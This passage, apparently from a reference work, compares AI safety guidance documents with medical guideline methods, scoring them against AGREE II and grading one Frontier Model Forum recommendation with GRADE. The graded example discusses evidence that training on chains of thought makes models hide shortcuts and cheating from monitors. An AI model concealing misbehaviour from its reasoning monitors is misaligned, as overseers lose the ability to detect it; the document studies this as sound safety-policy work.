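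| METR's *Common Elements* | People comparing company policies | Check against nine elements | The policies' own text | Description only | METR's part in devising such policies | Three editions in 16 months | None |
| Frontier Model Forum's briefs and reports | Frontier developers | Workshops and working groups | Members' practice, some research | "As appropriate", "all else equal" | Members' funding, often no named authors | New documents as topics arise | Indirect, as evidence of good practice |
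| NIST's AI 800-1 | Model developers | Two drafts with public comment | Mostly expert judgement | Voluntary practices, with records to keep | Government authorship | Second draft, January 2025 | None |
| RAND's security levels | Developers' security teams | Analysis of 38 ways to steal weights | Attack methods and expert estimates | Preliminary measures | Named authors and advisers | Extension to algorithmic insights | None |
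| SaferAI's framework | Frontier developers | Adaptation of older industries' methods | Practice in aviation and nuclear power | Firm, with numerical limits | Named authors | One 2025 paper | None |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Frontier developers | Joint drafting | Model tests and existing frameworks | Red and yellow lines | The laboratory trains its own models | Version 2.0 after a year | None |
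| EU Code of Practice (independent chairs) | Companies that provide general-purpose models | Three public drafts, nearly 1,000 participants | Participants' expertise and existing guidance | Commitments | Named chairs | Possible without amending the Act | Recognised way to comply with the AI Act |

How firmly a medical panel words its recommendations depends largely on how certain the evidence is, while the wording of the AI documents depends more on their legal standing. The EU Code has some of the firmest wording because companies use it to show that they comply with a law, but its drafters had no better evidence than the Forum's members.

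### The documents against AGREE II

Documents that weren't developed like clinical guidelines tend to score badly on AGREE II, so its six domains are more useful here as a checklist than for scoring.

The documents do best in the **scope and purpose** domain. Most state their aim and their readers, and Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers that the Singapore Consensus is "not a policy document". But none of them starts from a question that compares a practice with an alternative. The advice to give agents the least access they need, for example, doesn't specify whether the alternative is unlimited access or fixed limits, and the benefit depends heavily on which one a company uses now.

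On **stakeholder involvement**, the documents include many professionals but very few of the people who would be harmed. About 30 civil-society groups and 18 companies reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. WHO's panel went further by giving two people with obesity a vote. For AI, the equivalents might be parents of teenagers who confide in chatbots, or staff at a hospital hit by ransomware. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists involving affected people as an open problem, because methods for doing it systematically are limited and organisations underuse the ones they have.

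**Rigour of development** has the most items, eight of the 23. The first two assess whether the search for evidence was systematic and the criteria for selecting it were clear, as printed in *Quality appraisal of clinical practice guidelines*, a review of advice on overactive parathyroid glands. None of the AI documents reports a systematic search that an outsider could repeat. The closest is RAND's targeted literature review for its work on algorithmic insights. *Open Problems* is also a structured literature review, but it gives no search terms or selection rules, and it is a research agenda, not a guideline.

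None of these documents rates the certainty of its evidence on a scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest, because every section identifies evidence gaps and the introduction separates risks with robust evidence from those that rest on theory. The documents do better on the remaining items in this domain, external review and updating. NIST, the EU's chairs and the Report's writers all sent drafts to outsiders, and METR updates faster than most medical panels.

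The documents vary most in clarity of presentation. A company can tell whether it has met the EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, but not whether it has published test results "as appropriate".

**Applicability** covers the obstacles to using advice and the resources it requires. The Forum does this well because its members run the tests and can report, for example, that a test takes days or weeks. NIST's lists of records are also practical. None of the documents has much on financial costs, which is a serious gap for smaller companies, though it matters little for the largest.

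**Editorial independence** is the weakest domain. The UK government's rules for the first International AI Safety Report required transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The contributor pages of the 2026 edition list affiliations but include no individual statements about shares, fees or grants, and the Singapore contributor list is similar. The 2026 edition usefully marks with an asterisk each reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such companies. This helps address a concern like the one Cochrane's reviewers raised about trials paid for by drug makers, because readers can see which evidence comes from the industry.

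Contributors from outside AI companies can also have conflicts of interest. Groups paid to test models stand to gain when guidance calls for outside testing, and a non-profit may depend on a donor with strong views about AI risk. A one-page declaration from each contributor would disclose most of these conflicts without exposing dangerous information.

Medicine often fails the same test. *Preventing malaria in international travellers*, a 2014 evaluation, scored five guidelines, including those of WHO, the UK and the US:

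| Domain | Range across the five guidelines |
|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 14–92% |
| Stakeholder involvement | 17–58% |
| Rigour of development | 9–22% |
| Clarity of presentation | 47–72% |
| Applicability | 4–13% |
| Editorial independence | 0% for four, 50% for the US |

WHO's guideline scored 12% for rigour and 0% for independence. AGREE II measures what a guideline reports, so a panel with no conflicts of interest would still score 0% for independence if it published nothing about them. In *Scope, content and quality of clinical pharmacy practice guidelines*, rigour was the lowest-scoring domain. So the AI documents fall short of medicine's standard, but so does a lot of the advice that doctors use.

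### Grading one piece of AI advice

One recommendation in the Frontier Model Forum's brief on chains of thought is "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" The example below applies the medical method to it to show what the method would add. The ratings and wording are this reference's own, and no panel has discussed them.

The first job is to turn the advice into a question:

- **Population:** reasoning models in reinforcement learning, at a company that uses their written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. The "patient" is a training run.
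- **Intervention:** rewarding or penalising what the model writes in its reasoning.
- **Comparison:** the same training, with a score for the result only.
- **Outcomes:** the four in the next table.

| Outcome | Importance | What the evidence suggests | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of misbehaviour that the model doesn't mention | Critical | It rises | Low |
| Total misbehaviour | Critical | Unclear | Very low |
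| Serious harm to people outside the company | Critical | No studies | Not rated |
| Ability at useful tasks | Important | No direct comparison | Very low |

The first rating starts at high because OpenAI's researchers applied pressure to the reasoning on purpose, which is close enough to a controlled experiment. Google's accidental penalty, which roughly tripled the share of unmentioned shortcuts, points the same way, so the rating doesn't drop for inconsistency. It drops one level for imprecision because the results come from a few runs. It drops another for indirectness, to low, because some of those runs used small models and a company training its largest model needs to know what would happen there. Publication bias is possible, since a company that graded its model's reasoning and saw no change has little reason to publish the result, but nobody can check.

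Total misbehaviour gets a lower rating because signs of cheating became more common in Google's run, but Google hasn't published how they changed in a comparable run without the penalty. Developers already leave most reasoning ungraded and their models keep improving, so abstaining probably reduces ability only slightly.

A panel might then write:

> Developers should not reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought (conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence). A developer that wants to train reasoning steps directly should measure monitorability before and after, and publish both results with its reasons. Developers should check what the grader can see before and during every training run (good practice statement).

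The last part needs no rating, because checking one's own equipment for mistakes takes little effort and has no obvious drawback, and a trial of whether to do it would waste money.

Some panel members could reasonably argue for a strong recommendation. GRADE allows one on weak evidence when an option might cause catastrophic harm, and a company that trains its models to hide their intentions could lose a warning it badly needs. But training the reasoning steps might make models safer, as the Forum acknowledges, and a strong recommendation would discourage companies from finding out. A conditional recommendation seems slightly better for now.

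Unlike the Forum's one-line version, the exercise shows that "look nice" covers at least three kinds of training: penalising admissions of cheating, tidying up the style, and rewarding correct steps. Nearly all the evidence is about the first. A company that penalises long-winded reasoning would be doing something that neither Google nor OpenAI measured, and it might do no harm.

The graded version also replaces "all else equal" with guidance a company can act on. It states the main exception and recommends that developers who use it publish measurements.

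There is no evidence on the most important outcome. Unmentioned shortcuts are what medical researchers call a surrogate, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, as cholesterol is for heart attacks. Surrogates are useful, but drugs that improve one sometimes fail to help patients. WHO's reviewers used 5% weight loss as the smallest difference that matters, but nobody has set a comparable figure for how many unmentioned shortcuts a monitoring system can tolerate.

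Better evidence would be fairly easy to get. A company could take one small model and let the grader see the reasoning in 0%, 1%, 10% or 100% of training episodes, with five runs at each level and a preregistered analysis plan. These twenty runs would show whether an accidental exposure of 8%, like Anthropic's, does any damage. AI developers can repeat an experiment on identical copies of a model, which medical researchers can't do with patients.

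### Which open problems a guideline could fix

A guideline helps most when the knowledge exists and practitioners aren't using it consistently. *Open Problems* sorts its 39 problems into three types, and a count by stage of the risk-management process shows where each type occurs:

| Stage | Missing consensus | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
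| Identification | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **19** | **12** |

The number of problems listed for an area doesn't measure its difficulty. *Open Problems* warns that a short list may mean researchers don't understand the area well enough to say what is wrong.

**Missing consensus** is mostly a problem for research. A panel can't make unlearning permanent or design a capability test that stays valid as models improve. It could still label the present methods "low certainty", which would stop a company from presenting them as proven. A panel could do more about one of the eight problems, how much access outside testers should get. That decision partly requires weighing a better test against the risk of a leak, which is the kind of judgment panels are meant to make.

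**Conflict with established risk management** is the largest and most mixed group. Some of these problems need a choice between reasonable options, such as whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A panel of AI researchers and safety engineers could settle that in a few meetings. Others come from missing data. *Open Problems* reports that many controls for frontier AI have no sustained record of use, and a panel would lack that data too.

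**Poor implementation** includes some problems that seem well suited to a guideline. For example, developers judge added risk from biological weapons against different baselines, and a panel might fix this simply by choosing one. A panel could also set a standard format for documentation. But four of the twelve problems explicitly involve incentives, including how to get truly independent assessors and how to encourage monitoring after release. A company that gains nothing from an independent assessor will not hire one just because a panel has graded the advice. Doctors follow guidelines partly because hospitals, insurers and courts take them into account, and the closest equivalents for AI developers are the EU Code and SB 53.

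By this rough count, a good guideline could settle perhaps a third of the 39 problems, mostly in the second and third groups, though someone else could sort the borderline cases differently.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Medical guidelines exist because hundreds of thousands of doctors can't each read every trial. METR's comparison covers only twelve AI companies, and the leading ones employ many of the people who do the research, so they have little need for summaries of it. They also write much of the advice and hold most of the evidence. *Open Problems* names developers among those who should work on 37 of its 39 problems. The two exceptions are how to stop companies from gaming risk categories and how to make outside assessors independent, because developers working on these would be designing checks on themselves.

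This objection works well against the guideline as a reading aid, but less well against it as a public standard. Regulators, judges, insurers and smaller developers need to know which practices have support, and they can't learn that from a company's internal research.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Cochrane's reviewers could at least read drug makers' published trial results, whereas AI developers can keep a failed test private indefinitely. According to *Open Problems*, outsiders who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, but companies worry that deeper access could lead to leaks. In many early "external" audits, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and sometimes could veto the publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include a common fund for audits, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.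 A guideline panel would need similar safeguards before it could trust its evidence.

Models also change within months, far faster than guideline panels usually work. AI assistance can solve part of this problem. Lin and colleagues report that their AI-assisted system took an average of 162 minutes per clinical question, including about 47 minutes of human experts' time. They also used it to update a ten-year-old recommendation on lens implants for cataract patients. In their evaluation, 67% agreed that the new version was clinically acceptable, compared with 13% for the old one, and the new version was about as good as an update by experts alone.

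Reading existing research faster doesn't produce new trials, which AI safety lacks. Advice about a way of working, such as not showing the grader a model's reasoning, should last longer than advice about a single model, which will always go out of date quickly. However, a new architecture could make even advice about ways of working obsolete.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case, because no trial will measure how many pandemics a safeguard prevented. Under GRADE, evidence on such outcomes would nearly always be rated very low, and giving every recommendation the same rating doesn't help anyone choose between them. Panels would have to grade the evidence on intermediate steps instead, such as whether a filter stops a determined attacker. They would still have to use their judgement about whether success at those steps would prevent a disaster, and they should say so in print.

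### Why weak evidence isn't a reason to give up

Medicine often issues advice on weak evidence and labels it as such, as WHO did with behavioural therapy for people on obesity drugs. AI advice could be graded in the same way, though the usual reason for not doing so is that the field is too young. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. A conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence is a way to act early while admitting that the advice may be wrong.

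Some of the evidence is also better than people assume. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

A panel would still downgrade this evidence. If half the novices had the models and 10% of the others would have succeeded anyway (an invented rate), the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models raised success to at least about 28%. It could easily have missed a smaller rise, which might still matter for something as dangerous as a pathogen. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

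*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, sets out 33 guidelines for running these trials. Several deal with problems that drug trials rarely have. Participants in the control group may quietly use a chatbot at home. The company may update the model during the trial, so researchers should keep to one version throughout. People also differ in how well they use AI, so researchers should plan before the trial to analyse beginners and experienced users separately.

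The paper also sets a stricter threshold for new claims that AI caused an effect, requiring a p-value below 0.005 where most fields accept 0.05. A trial that needs about 200 people per group at the usual threshold would need about 340 at the stricter one, and few companies will recruit 680 novices for each release. The stricter threshold may also be unsuited to testing for dangerous capabilities, because it reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real threat. That tradeoff is sensible for a claim that AI makes workers more productive, but a panel assessing bioweapons risk might prefer to accept more false alarms.

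Shared vocabulary would also help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that RAND uses "uplift" to mean any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI uses it to mean changes between model versions. Reviewers can't pool studies that measure different things under one name. The paper offers its own framework, which is untested, and calls for expert review and pilots before anyone uses it to inform policy.

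These trials measure the danger of giving novices a model, as a study of smoking measures the harm from cigarettes. They don't measure whether a safeguard works, which developers need to know. To find out, researchers would have to compare people using the model with its filters, people using it without them, and people with only the internet. Such a trial could support a graded recommendation about filters, but it would be expensive and would need tight security around the unfiltered model.

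Everyday harms are easier to study. Bengio and colleagues call for real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, with a cautious, gradual rollout like that of a new drug. A company with hundreds of millions of users could give a new model to a random tenth of them first and compare signs of distress between the two groups after a month. Such signs are common enough to count, and a careful company would learn of a problem before everyone had the model. The medical method fits AI best for harms like these, yet oddly little of the existing guidance concentrates on them.

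### Closer models from engineering and security

For some decisions, engineering codes are a better model than clinical guidelines. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote its boiler code after years of deadly explosions. Committees that include manufacturers revise it regularly, and many US states have made it law. Codes like this draw on accident investigations and physical theory, with few randomised trials. Safety engineers also rank designs that are safe in themselves above guards, and guards above warnings to the user. For AI, that would put filtering the training data ahead of filtering conversations, and both ahead of terms of use. The ranking applies only partly to AI, because *Open Problems* reports that removing data seems to work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Security standards suit the protection of model weights,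 where attackers adapt and the natural test is to hire someone to break in. A developer could reasonably use a security standard for its weights, a code built on incident reports for its test environments, and graded recommendations for choices about training, where experiments are cheap enough to repeat.
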